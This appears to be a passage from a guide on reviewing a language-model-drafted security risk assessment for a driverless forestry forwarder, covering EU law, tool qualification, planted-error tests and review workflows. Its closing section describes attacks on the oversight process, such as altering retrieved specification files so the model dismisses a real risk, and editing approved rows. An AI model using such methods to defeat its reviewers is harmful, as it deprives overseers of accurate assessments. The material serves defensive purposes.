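| 2 December 2027 | AI Act: duties for the listed high-risk uses |
| 11 December 2027 | Cyber Resilience Act in full |
| 2 August 2028 | AI Act: duties for high-risk AI in certain products; matching requirements for machinery |

The Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027, according to the official text as corrected in July 2023. Some notices still give a different date. The Cyprus News Agency's *Από αρχές 2027 σε εφαρμογή ο νέος Κανονισμός ΕΕ για τα μηχανήματα* (2026), published on 5 October, gives 14 January.

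Manufacturers have asked the Commission to delay the Machinery Regulation's security requirements until 11 December 2027. CECIMO, the European machine tool industry association, gives the main reasons in its *Joint industry call on cybersecurity and Machinery Regulation* (2026): the requirements are unclear, the relevant standards would not arrive until late 2026, and companies would have to go through two rounds of compliance. The European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) opposes a delay. The Commission did not commit to one at a meeting in November 2025, according to *Key takeaways from the November 2025 MEG meeting* by CECE, which represents the construction equipment industry.

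The EU does not appear to have granted the delay. A forwarder first sold in spring 2027 would therefore have to meet the security requirements of the Machinery Regulation some months before the Cyber Resilience Act fully applies. If no harmonised standard covers a requirement by then, the manufacturer has to explain in its file how it met that requirement by other means, so weak reasoning in the risk assessment becomes a bigger problem.

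The declaration may also have to be electronic, though this would not change who is responsible for its contents. FEM's *Machinery sector only industry excluded from transition period in Omnibus IV*, a joint statement by manufacturers, objects to a proposal that would make electronic declarations compulsory for machinery from January 2027 without a transition period. The Council of the EU (2026) has sent a text of the proposal to the European Parliament.

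### Whether the drafting tool is a high-risk AI system

The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, explicitly requires human oversight of high-risk systems. Under Article 14, the people overseeing such a system must be able to understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias, and disregard or override its output. If the drafting tool were high-risk, its design would have to make this possible, and the company using it would have to assign competent people to oversee it.

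A system can be high-risk because its use is listed in Annex III, which includes recruitment and the operation of critical infrastructure but not drafting a forwarder's risk assessment. A system can also be high-risk because it is a safety component of a product that needs assessment by an outside body. Whether the drafting tool is high-risk therefore depends on the definition of a safety component. The EU changed that definition in July 2026 through an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI (*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, 2026).

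The new definition gives some support for classifying the tool as high-risk. It covers components intended to prevent or reduce risks to health and safety, and components whose failure endangers people. A risk assessment serves to prevent harm, and if the tool leaves out satellite jamming and nobody notices, the forwarder may go on sale without a defence against it. The omnibus exempts AI used only for non-safety aspects of functions such as user assistance or automation, unless its failure would endanger health and safety, so a vendor could not avoid the rules simply by calling a safety tool an assistant.

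But a safety component has to be a component of a product or of an AI system, and the drafting tool stays in the office when the forwarder leaves the factory. The rule about dangerous failures limits an exemption, so it is hard to read it as making every office program whose mistakes might eventually hurt someone a component of the machine. The tool's mistakes also reach the machine only through engineers who can correct them. A recital on critical infrastructure in the original AI Act says that components used solely for cybersecurity should not count as safety components. Finally, if the forwarder does not need an outside assessment, the tool cannot be high-risk by this route.

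The second reading is stronger, though there is no known ruling on this kind of tool. It is weaker if the model does more than draft. A model that sets the forwarder's stopping distance while the machine is moving would affect safety directly, and the argument about the office would no longer apply.

The July 2026 changes make the question less important for this manufacturer. The omnibus moved machinery from Section A to Section B of the AI Act's list of product laws. Most of the Act, including Article 14, therefore no longer applies directly to high-risk AI related to machinery. The Commission must instead add requirements to the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. These will reflect the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems, so they should include human oversight. Until harmonised standards for high-risk AI exist under the Machinery Regulation, manufacturers may rely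 on those recognised under the AI Act.

The outcome can differ for other products. Lifts remain in Section A, so Article 14 will apply directly to high-risk AI in a lift from August 2028. A tool that helps operate an electricity grid could fall under the critical infrastructure entry from December 2027. In both cases, there is still a good argument that these provisions do not cover a tool that only drafts documents.

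The company currently has one duty under the AI Act as a user of the drafting tool. It must take measures to support its staff's AI literacy, considering their knowledge and the context in which they use the system. It does not have to guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. A short course on how the tool fails would probably satisfy this duty, but it would not give a mechanical engineer the skills to review security.

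### What the security standards ask of reviewers

Standards cover some of what the law leaves out. They are voluntary unless a contract or a law makes them binding, but assessors use them to judge whether a company worked carefully.

IEC 62443-4-1, which covers product development, requires a manufacturer to assign security work to people with demonstrated expertise. The development team must check that the threat model is correct and reconsider it at least once a year after release. A review of the security requirements must include developers, testers, a security adviser and someone who represents the customers. Testers must also be independent of the developers, to a degree that depends on the test.

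ISO/SAE 21434 likewise requires competent people in cybersecurity roles. When a company decides to have a product's cybersecurity assessed, it must appoint someone who can judge the work independently. It must also manage any tool that can influence the product's cybersecurity, such as a model that drafts attack paths. This can include controlling access to the tool and using it according to its instructions.

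When a model writes the draft, a reviewer's independence from the author is not quite enough. A colleague who did not write the prompt is independent of the engineer who did, but both may have read the same draft before forming a view. If Siddique is right about how drafts narrow a search, both can miss the same threat. It would be more useful for the reviewer to list threats before seeing the draft, though neither standard specifically requires this.

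Cybersecurity agencies from the United States, Australia, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom also issued *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* in December 2025. Operational technology means the computers that control physical equipment. The agencies advise operators to understand the technology, justify each use, set up governance and testing, and build in human oversight and safe ways to fail. They warn against letting language models make safety decisions, and treat engineering data such as network diagrams as sensitive.

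The guidance is not binding, and it mainly covers AI in running plants, not documents written during design. Still, if nobody checks a model's rating, a safety decision such as whether a machine gets a safeguard can rest on the output of a model that never had access to the machine.

### When a standard asks whether a tool is trustworthy

Functional safety engineers have long had to justify the software tools they use, because a faulty compiler can put a bug into a correctly written braking program. ISO 26262-8, part of the safety standard for road vehicles, contains a method for deciding how much evidence a tool needs. The standard does not apply to a forwarder, but the method's reasoning transfers well.

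The user first asks whether a fault in the tool could introduce an error or fail to detect one. If it could, the tool has an impact of TI2, and otherwise TI1. The user then rates how likely the rest of the process is to prevent or detect the error, from TD1 (high confidence) through TD2 (medium) to TD3 (anything less). These ratings give the tool confidence level:

- TI1, or TI2 with TD1: TCL1, which requires no qualification.
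- TI2 with TD2: TCL2.
- TI2 with TD3: TCL3, which demands the strongest evidence.

A drafting tool is TI2 because it can leave out a threat, so its confidence level depends on the review. The table applies the scheme to three errors in the forwarder's assessment, using illustrative detection ratings.

| Error in the draft | What could detect it | Detection | Confidence level |
|---|---|---|---|
| A requirement number that does not exist | A program that looks up every number | TD1 | TCL1 |
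| "Difficult" window of opportunity on a public forest road | A reviewer who knows the site | TD2 | TCL2 |
| No mention of satellite jamming | Only someone who thinks of jamming | TD3 | TCL3 |

The most demanding case determines the level, so the tool is rated TCL3. The experiments on automation bias make it hard to defend claiming TD1 for everything on the grounds that an expert reads every draft, at least until the company has measured how often its own reviewers restore a missing threat.

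IEC 61508-3, part of the general functional safety standard, classifies development tools by their effect on the machine's executable code. A compiler is in the top class, T3, because it produces code. A test tool that could overlook a defect is T2. A text editor or a requirements tool that generates no code is T1. This classification made sense when people wrote all the text, but read literally, it also puts a model that drafts a risk assessment in T1, even though the model could cause the team to leave out an entire safeguard.

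The draft of ISO/IEC TS 22440-1, a technical specification on functional safety and AI, has an annex on AI-based tools, which makes it the closest thing to a standard for this case. The draft can change before publication, so a manufacturer should not base a claim of conformity on it.

### Why a language model is hard to qualify

ISO 26262-8 offers four ways to qualify a tool, and each is awkward for a language model.

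A company can show that the tool has worked well in past use if it has a systematic record of faults for the same version and a comparable purpose. Local hosting helps because the company can freeze the model, whereas an outside provider may change or withdraw it. But people can record only the faults they notice, so the record is weak evidence that the model has not missed threats. The company can also evaluate how the supplier developed the tool, or choose one developed under a safety standard. Open-weight models do not generally come with that kind of evidence about their development.

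That leaves validation, in which the company tests the tool against its specification. A compiler has a language definition that determines what a correct translation is, but nothing comparable defines a complete threat list for a new forwarder, and competent analysts disagree on the ratings. Validation also works best when faults are repeatable. A compiler that mishandles a certain construction will do so every time, so the supplier can publish a warning. A language model may answer a question correctly and then fail when the question is reworded or after someone adds a file to the document store.

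Setting the model to always choose the most probable token makes tests easier to repeat, but it does not show how the model will respond to the next machine.

Test numbers are less reassuring than they look, too. Suppose the model completes 100 test rows without a serious error. If *n* tests produce no failures, the 95% upper limit for the true failure rate is

1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

After 100 tests, the true rate of bad rows could still be about 3%, or six in an assessment of 200 rows. This estimate assumes that the new machine resembles the test cases, but a driverless machine with a drone probably differs from the archived machines, which have drivers.

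### Qualifying the workflow instead

A company can treat the model as an unreliable contributor and collect evidence about the whole process, including the documents, prompts, automatic checks and reviewers, to estimate how many errors reach the signed assessment. This approach has some precedent in ISO 26262-8, where the detection rating already depends on the process around the tool.

One way to measure this is to take finished assessments, remove known threats from the drafts and give them to reviewers who do not know the originals. Suppose reviewers restore 21 of 30 missing threats. Their recovery rate is 70%, with a 95% range of about 51% to 85%. If separate tests show that the model leaves out 20% of known threats, then

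threats missing after review = 0.20 × (1 − 0.70) = 6%

The range for the reviewers alone puts the figure between about 3% and 10%. The company can compare this with what its experts miss when they work without the model. If they miss 4%, the drafting tool has not earned its place, however good the drafts look. (All these numbers are invented.)

The test includes only known threats, and reviewers who know they are being tested may read more carefully than usual. Thirty missing threats also give a wide margin of error. A small manufacturer may need years to collect enough cases, or may have to share them with others, which its confidentiality rules could prevent.

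The result applies only to the process the company tested. A new model, a rewritten prompt or a different group of reviewers can change it. Repeating the full test for every new file in the store would be impractical, but the company can run a small set of test cases after minor changes and repeat the full test when it replaces the model. It should write down in advance which changes require which test, because it will be tempted to call every change minor when a deadline is close.

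### The records an assessor would want

The Machinery Regulation requires manufacturers to document how they assessed a machine's risks and to keep those documents for at least ten years after the machine goes on the market. No European law specifies which records to keep when a language model drafts the assessment. The engineer who approved a rating may have left by the end of the ten years. The table shows what an assessor would need to reconstruct one decision about the forwarder.

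| Record | What an assessor can check with it |
|---|---|
| Model name, version and settings, with a checksum of the model file | Whether the company used the model it had tested |
| Prompt and system description | Whether the model received the right machine and the right question |
| Retrieved passages, with document versions | Whether "satellite position is cross-checked" came from this forwarder's specification or an older one |
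| Original output and results of automatic checks | What the model left out, and which warnings the reviewer saw |
| Every edit, with its date | Whether the expert changed "difficult" to "moderate", and when |
| Reviewer's name, role and relevant experience | Whether a competent person made the decision |
| Reasons for accepting, changing or rejecting an entry | Whether the decision holds up against the evidence |
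| The expert's own threat list, if made before reading the draft | Whether the review was independent of the model |

A checksum is a short code calculated from a file, and it changes if anyone alters the file. If the company hosts the model locally, it can also archive the model. It should still keep the original output, because the same model can produce a different answer on different hardware.

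Reviewers' written reasons are the most valuable part of the record and the easiest to fake. A reviewer who clicks "approved" 200 times leaves a complete log but almost no evidence of thought. For a severe risk, a sentence like "public road within 80 metres, so an attacker can park in radio range" gives an assessor a specific claim to dispute. Requiring a sentence for every trivial row would encourage people to paste the same one repeatedly, so it would be more sensible to require reasons for all high-impact risks and a sample of the rest.

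Good records can also matter in court. Under the new product liability rules, a court can order a manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence once an injured person has presented a plausible claim. If the manufacturer doesn't, the court can presume that the product was defective. A company with no records would also find it hard to show that anyone reviewed the draft. Some companies may still be tempted to keep fewer records, because they may show that a reviewer dismissed a warning without a reason.

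The log needs the same protection as the assessment because it contains the forwarder's weak points, extracts from confidential specifications and the attacks that the team considered but did not defend against. A company that hosts its model locally for confidentiality but sends the logs to an outside monitoring service discloses much of the information it was trying to protect.

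## A review procedure worked through for one machine

The seven steps below turn the checks from the earlier studies into a procedure for reviewing the draft for the driverless forwarder. Nobody appears to have tested the whole sequence, so the table gives the support for each step separately. All hours, counts and error rates for the forwarder are invented, but figures from named studies are real.

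The company has one security specialist, a machine engineer who knows the forwarder and its worksites, and a tool owner who looks after the locally hosted model and its document store. A product manager signs the assessment.

| Step | Who does it | Error it catches | Cost | Support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Test the tool on known weaknesses | Tool owner and specialist | A model that misses whole kinds of threat | 24 hours per model version | One study of two applications |
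| 2. List threats separately | Specialist; model | Threats that a draft would have kept the specialist from considering | 8 hours, needed without a model too | Experiments in other fields |
| 3. Merge the lists | Specialist and engineer | Duplicates and false threats | 3 hours | Argument |
| 4. Trace each claim to its source | Engineer | Claims about another machine or an old version | 2 minutes per row | One test of a model as checker; argument |
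| 5. Recompute each rating | Program and specialist | Wrong sums, and scores that do not fit the site | 2 minutes per row | Arithmetic for the sums; argument for the scores |
| 6. Search for what both missed | Engineer and service technician | Threats on neither list | 4 hours | Mostly argument |
| 7. Sign off | Product manager, advised by the specialist | Severe risks that nobody has resolved | 2 hours, needed without a model too | Law for the signature; argument for the rest |

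### Testing the tool on known weaknesses

Nobody has a complete list of threats to a real machine, so it is hard to tell how many a tool misses. In *ThreMoLIA*, Jedrzejewski, Fucci and Adamov (2025) note that there is no agreed benchmark for threat models. They and their colleagues later tested their tool on applications deliberately built with weaknesses so that people could practise attacks (Adamov, Fucci and colleagues, 2026, *Validating Threat Modeling Results with the Help of Vulnerable Test Applications*). Among these, a small cloud application had 7 known weaknesses and a mock bank had 63.

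ThreMoLIA, which combines a language model with retrieval, received diagrams and descriptions of each application but not the list of weaknesses. An expert then counted a weakness as covered if at least one threat described it or the condition that made it exploitable:

coverage = known weaknesses covered / all known weaknesses

The tool covered all 7 weaknesses in the cloud application. For the bank, it covered 46 of 63 with only a data flow diagram, 54 with some project documents and 52 with more of them, so more documents do not guarantee better coverage. Combining the last two results raised coverage to 58. Microsoft's Threat Modeling Tool, which applies fixed rules to a diagram, covered 4 of 7 for the cloud application and 35 of 63 for the bank.

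The model was GPT-5 on OpenAI's servers, so a company has to repeat the test with the model it hosts. GPT-5 may have seen both applications in training, although the researchers renamed them. The researchers did not deduct points for irrelevant threats, so a tool could score well by listing every threat it can generate. The forwarder's manufacturer should count the irrelevant threats too, because its specialist will have to read them.

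The company can test the model on one of its older machines, since it probably can't find a deliberately vulnerable forwarder. The tool owner collects weaknesses that were found after the machine's original assessment, for example through customer reports or penetration tests, and gives the model the documents as they stood before those weaknesses were found. Suppose the model covers 14 of 20 weaknesses but misses all three that involve radio links. The specialist then knows that the forwarder's draft is likely to be thin on radio links.

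No model has trained on the company's confidential list, which is an advantage over public test applications, but the list contains only weaknesses that somebody eventually found.

Jedrzejewski and colleagues also plan metamorphic tests, which can reveal faults without a known correct answer. The tester changes the input in a way that should have a predictable effect on the output. For example, if the tool owner adds a second radio link to the forwarder's description, the threats to the first link should stay on the list. If they disappear, the tool has a fault.

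### Two lists and an estimate of what is missing

The specialist lists the threats to the forwarder before she sees the model's list, which might narrow her search. The model also works without seeing hers. Keeping the lists separate loses some of the benefit of having the model criticise a finished analysis, but it lets the company estimate how many threats are missing from both.

She lists 30 threats and the model lists 25. When she and the engineer merge the lists, they find 15 threats on both, so the merged list has 40. The model found half of the specialist's threats. If it finds half of all threats, its 25 are half of the total, and the total is about 50. The general formula, which *Defect Management Strategies in Software Development* (2012) describes for two reviewers of the same software, is:

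estimated total = *A* × *B* / *C* = 30 × 25 / 15 = 50

*A* and *B* are the lengths of the two lists, and *C* is the number of shared entries. By this estimate, about 10 threats are missing from both lists. Because the lists are short, the margin of error on the total is also about 10, so the number missing could be anywhere from none to 20. *Predicting Defect Content and Quality Assurance Effectiveness by Combining Expert Judgment* (2014) puts the minimum for suitable estimates at four inspectors. *Context Engineering* (2026) points out that if the lists share no entries, the formula divides by zero and gives no estimate.

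The estimate of missed threats also depends on how strictly the two people match entries. If they count 18 shared threats instead of 15, it falls from 10 to about 5. False threats on the model's list raise the estimate. If 5 of the 10 threats that only the model listed are false, removing them lowers the estimate from 10 to 5. The specialist therefore has to remove false threats before she calculates the estimate.

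The estimate is too low because the model and the specialist tend to miss the same threats. The formula assumes that the model is as likely to find a threat the specialist missed as one she found, but in practice both will tend to find the threats that textbooks describe and miss those peculiar to forestry.

The mock bank shows the size of this error in one case. If the combined result contains everything from the two results, they shared 48 weaknesses (54 + 52 − 58). The formula then gives a total of 58.5, which suggests that almost nothing is missing, but 5 of the 63 weaknesses were on neither list. A model and a person should share fewer blind spots than two results from the same model. Still, the company should treat 10 as a reason to keep looking, and not take a low estimate as proof that the list is complete.

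### Tracing claims and recomputing ratings

The model now drafts about five attack paths for each of the 40 threats, with ratings and reasons, which makes 200 rows. Each row contains claims about the machine, such as "the position receiver rejects weak signals". After the automatic citation check, the engineer opens each cited passage and decides whether it supports the claim and applies to this version of the forwarder.

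Giving this job to another model would be unwise. In *Expediting data extraction using a large language model* (2025), researchers planted errors in a table of facts from research papers and had a model check it. They swapped entries between rows and between columns, which put wrong data in 40 cells, and inserted four pieces of random text. The model recognised one piece of random text but detected none of the wrong data. It cited page numbers in support of the wrong data, so a page number beside a claim is not evidence that anyone has read the page.

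A program recomputes the sums and the risk values, but it can't judge whether the scores behind them fit the site. For rows with a severe impact, the specialist should therefore score the five attack-potential factors before the software shows her the model's scores. She asks the engineer who uses the forest road, enters "moderate" for the window of opportunity, and then sees the model's score of "difficult". She and the engineer discuss the difference if it changes the feasibility rating. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, recommends recording the reviewer's judgement first and tracking how often it differs from the model's. If the two never differ, either the draft is excellent or the specialist is seeing the model's scores before she enters her own.

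### What ten planted errors can tell the company

Before the review, the tool owner plants ten errors in the draft and keeps a list of them. The specialist knows that there are planted errors but not where they are. She finds 7, so her detection rate is 70%. With *p* = 0.7, *n* = 10 errors and *z* = 1.96, the 95% range is:

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z* × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

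This gives a range of roughly 40% to 89%, so she may miss more than half of such errors or only one in nine. If she catches 28 out of 40, the range narrows to about 55% to 82%. A small company can reach 40 by combining the results of four assessments, provided the reviewer and the kind of errors stay the same.

Some of the planted errors should be deletions. For *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and had AI systems review them. The best system caught 71, and together the systems caught 93. The seven they all missed were omissions. Omissions may be particularly hard for clinicians to spot too, according to *For the record*, a review of studies on automatically drafted medical notes. In the forwarder's draft, the tool owner should delete attack paths rather than whole threats, because the specialist has already seen the merged threat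 list.

Planted errors may also be easier to find than the model's own. Ghanem proposes a ratio that measures this:

ratio = share of the model's own errors that the reviewer misses / share of planted errors that the reviewer misses

A ratio above 1 means the reviewer tends to be weak where the model is weak. Suppose half of the forwarder's rows concern subjects familiar from any office network and the other half concern forestry.

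| | Rows | Wrong rows | Reviewer misses | Wrong rows left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar subjects, such as passwords | 100 | 5 | 10% | 0.5 |
| Forestry subjects, such as satellite signals in a forest | 100 | 25 | 50% | 12.5 |
| All | 200 | 30 | | 13 |

If the tool owner spreads the planted errors evenly over both kinds of row, the specialist misses 30% of them on average. The company would then expect 9 of the 30 wrong rows to remain after her review. But most of the model's errors are in the half where she is weaker, so 13 remain. She misses 43% of the model's errors, about 1.4 times her miss rate for the planted ones. The tool owner can reduce the problem by planting most of the errors in the forestry rows, where the model was weak in the test of the older machine.

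After the review, a program must check that every planted error has been removed and every deleted path restored. Otherwise the company could sign an assessment that still contains these deliberate errors.

### Searching for what both missed

The overlap estimate suggests that about ten threats are on neither list. Asking the model to look again takes little effort but probably won't find many of them. In *Cross-Context Review* (2026), models that reviewed work in a new session caught 48% of factual errors but only 19% of missing items. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) tested two open-weight reviewers on scientific papers with planted errors. Both caught less than 3%, while the strongest systems caught 57% to 73% of the subtle errors. The two were built specifically to review machine learning papers, so their results are weak evidence about open-weight models in general, but a company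 should test its own model before relying on a second pass.

The engineer and a service technician can search for missing threats more systematically with a grid that has a row for each asset and columns for confidentiality, integrity and availability. They enter every threat from the merged list in its cell, then look at the empty cells. In the row for position data, the integrity cell contains counterfeit satellite signals, but the availability cell is empty. They ask what could deprive the forwarder of its position and identify jamming.

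The two can't use a grid to find an asset that nobody has listed, so they should also go to a worksite and follow the forwarder through a day, including refuelling, repairs and the night it spends unattended by the road. In the health data company's assessment, one practitioner found the server room problem only by visiting the office.

Suppose they find four more threats, including jamming. The specialist rates these herself, because the search was meant to go beyond the model's draft. The company can decide in advance to hold another session if the last one found any threat with a severe impact. This stopping rule is based on reasoning alone, but it is better than stopping when the scheduled time runs out.

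### What the product manager needs before signing

An assessment that the specialist worked on for a week can look the same as one she merely approved. Siddique suggests three questions that an outside assessor can ask to tell them apart, and the product manager can ask them first:

- Who worked first on each part of the analysis, and what had they seen?
- If the model drafted a part first, what shows that it was good enough at that task?
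- Where did the findings come from?

For the forwarder, 30 of the 44 threats were on the specialist's own list, 10 came only from the model, and 4 came from the search on site. If 40 had come from the model and the specialist had only edited them, the assessment could hardly be much better than the model's own list. The attack paths are a weaker part of the assessment because the model drafted nearly all of them, so the manager should ask for the planted-error results as well.

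The manager does not sign while a severe risk is unresolved, and the specialist must be able to mark a risk unresolved without anyone's permission. An assessor can later check the answers using the records described in the previous section.

### When the tool costs more time than it saves

The specialist would list threats and the manager would sign even without a model, so those hours don't count. The tool saves the time needed to write 200 rows by hand, but it adds checking, corrections and some fixed work:

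net hours saved = rows × (*d* − *c* − *w* × *k*) / 60 − *f*

Here *d* is the time to write a row by hand (12 minutes) and *c* the time to check a drafted row (4 minutes). The share of wrong rows is *w*, and correcting one takes *k* (15 minutes, because the reviewer first has to understand what went wrong). The fixed work *f* is 10 hours: 3 for merging, 3 for planting errors and 4 for the search on site.

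| Share of rows wrong | Writing time saved | Checking and correcting | Fixed work | Net hours saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 40.0 | 20.8 | 10 | 9.2 |
| 33% | 40.0 | 30.0 | 10 | 0 |
| 50% | 40.0 | 38.3 | 10 | −8.3 |

With these numbers, the tool stops saving time when a third of the rows are wrong. If 15% are wrong, it saves just over a working day per assessment, so three assessments make up for the 24 hours spent testing the model. A company that replaces its model twice a year and assesses one machine a year would always spend more time on testing than the tool saves.

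The calculation assumes that reviewers correct every wrong row. Reviewers who miss errors spend less time on corrections, so a careless review makes the tool appear to save more time. The company should therefore never report the hours saved without the detection rate. Even if using the tool takes more time than it saves, the ten threats that the model added to the specialist's list may be worth eight hours.

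The company should measure the hours spent instead of asking people whether the tool helps. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* covers trials in which a model drafted replies to patients. Clinicians edited nearly all the drafts before sending them. The measured time savings were inconsistent, but many clinicians still felt less burdened.

### How the review fails

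The specialist may approve rows without reading them. If 30 of 200 rows are wrong and she is expected to detect 17 of them, she should change about 17 rows. If she changes only two, the draft may be unusually good, but the planted errors will show whether she read it. Ghanem recommends comparing how often reviewers overrule the machine with its measured error rate, and recording how long each review takes. A specialist who approves 200 rows in half an hour has spent an average of nine seconds on each.

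A reviewer who actually reads the text can catch many errors. *For the record* reports that human review reduced clinically significant errors in speech recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. But those reviewers could compare the notes with what had been said, whereas a specialist can't compare a risk assessment with an attack that hasn't happened yet.

Suppose the tool works well and five product teams each send the specialist a 200-row draft every week. She has 25 hours a week for reviews, or 1.5 minutes per row, which is less than she needs just to check the scores. The company must therefore limit the number of drafts or decide which rows she can skip.

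Ghanem hypothesizes that people who must approve everything at high volume catch less than people who audit a sample. He restricts this to actions with limited or reversible consequences, and it would be reckless to apply it to threats that could kill someone. The specialist could read every row with a severe impact and a sample of the others. If 60 of the 200 rows are severe, she has five minutes for each, before allowing any time for the sample. However, the model also drafted the impact ratings, so somebody has to check all of those first. Otherwise she may never see a fatal threat that the model rated as moderate.

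The number of rows a company can safely skip depends on the reviewer's accuracy, which companies tend to assume. *READY or Not* (2026) examines policies for deciding which of an AI agent's cases go to a person. If people handle 80% of those cases correctly, 318 of 496 policies meet their reliability target, compared with 472 at 85%. Ten planted errors are too few to distinguish 80% from 85%, so a company with only that many results should choose the more cautious policy.

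The model's accuracy isn't enough to predict the workload either. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites two systems from the same research whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same reliability, one needed humans to review 39.2% of cases and the other 29.6%.

A junior engineer working without an expert can trace sources, run the recalculation and fill in the grid. These tasks need care and knowledge of the machine more than security experience. But the junior can't make the independent threat list that the rest of the procedure depends on, and may not recognise a serious flaw when they see one.

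*Invisible Orchestrators Suppress Protective Behavior and Dissociate Power-Holders* (2026) reports a tiny pretest in which a programmer and two clinical psychologists read a software specification with three planted errors. All three noticed the ethical problem, but only the programmer noticed the weakness that let an attacker send commands to the database, and the psychologists had no reason to think they had missed anything.

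A company without a specialist could hire one for two or three days to make the independent list and review the severe rows. If it can't, the junior's version is useful preparation for an assessment, but nobody should sign it as a finished assessment.

### Attacks on the review itself

An attacker who wants a weakness to stay in the forwarder could interfere with the people meant to find it. Ditz, Lazar and colleagues (2025), in *Secure Human Oversight of AI*, treat human oversight as a system that needs its own threat analysis. The group, which includes several staff of Germany's Federal Office for Information Security, applies STRIDE to the links between the AI system, its overseers, their software and their superiors.

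Besides confidentiality, integrity and availability, they want to protect four things that make oversight effective. The table applies these to the forwarder's review, with safeguards adapted to a small company.

| What the reviewer needs | How someone could undermine it | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| A correct understanding of the system | Altering files in the document store | Trace claims to the released specification, not to the store's copy |
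| The power to change the result | Editing rows after the review | Store a checksum with each approval; compare it before signing |
| Control over their own decisions | Threats, pressure or a stolen login | Strong login; a second approver for severe risks; someone outside the project to report to |
| The intention to do the job properly | Bribery | A second approver; a log that reviewers can't edit |

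The document store needs particular care because one altered sentence can affect many rows. If somebody changes the specification to say, falsely, that the forwarder checks its satellite position against the movement of its wheels, the model will treat a real risk as already reduced. It will also cite the passage correctly, so the automatic check will find nothing wrong. The engineer will notice only if she opens the original in the design archive. Few people should be able to write to the store, and the tool owner should regularly compare its files with the originals.

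A stolen login is dangerous for a different reason, because the log will show that the specialist approved the change and she may be unable to prove that she didn't. Ditz and colleagues recommend encryption, monitoring for intruders, simulated attacks, and training that prepares reviewers for deception, coercion and bribery. They also want reviewers to have a secure way to report pressure.

The pressure can also come from a manager with a delivery date, who can keep asking the specialist to "take another look" at a high rating until it becomes a medium one. A second approver who reports to the same manager gives little protection, so Ghanem wants reviewers to be independent of the team that builds or operates the model. A company with only one specialist could have an outside consultant confirm any reduction in a severe risk's rating that does not follow from a change to the machine.

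The lists of planted errors and old weaknesses need protection too. A reviewer who has seen the planted errors can get a perfect score without reading anything else, and an attacker could learn from the test results which threats the company tends to overlook. Ghanem advises treating such test sets as sensitive and replacing them regularly.

Ditz and colleagues' analysis is theoretical, and they don't estimate how often anyone attacks a review. An intruder who can alter the document store can usually read it too, and may prefer to copy details of the forwarder's unfixed weaknesses instead of tampering with the review.
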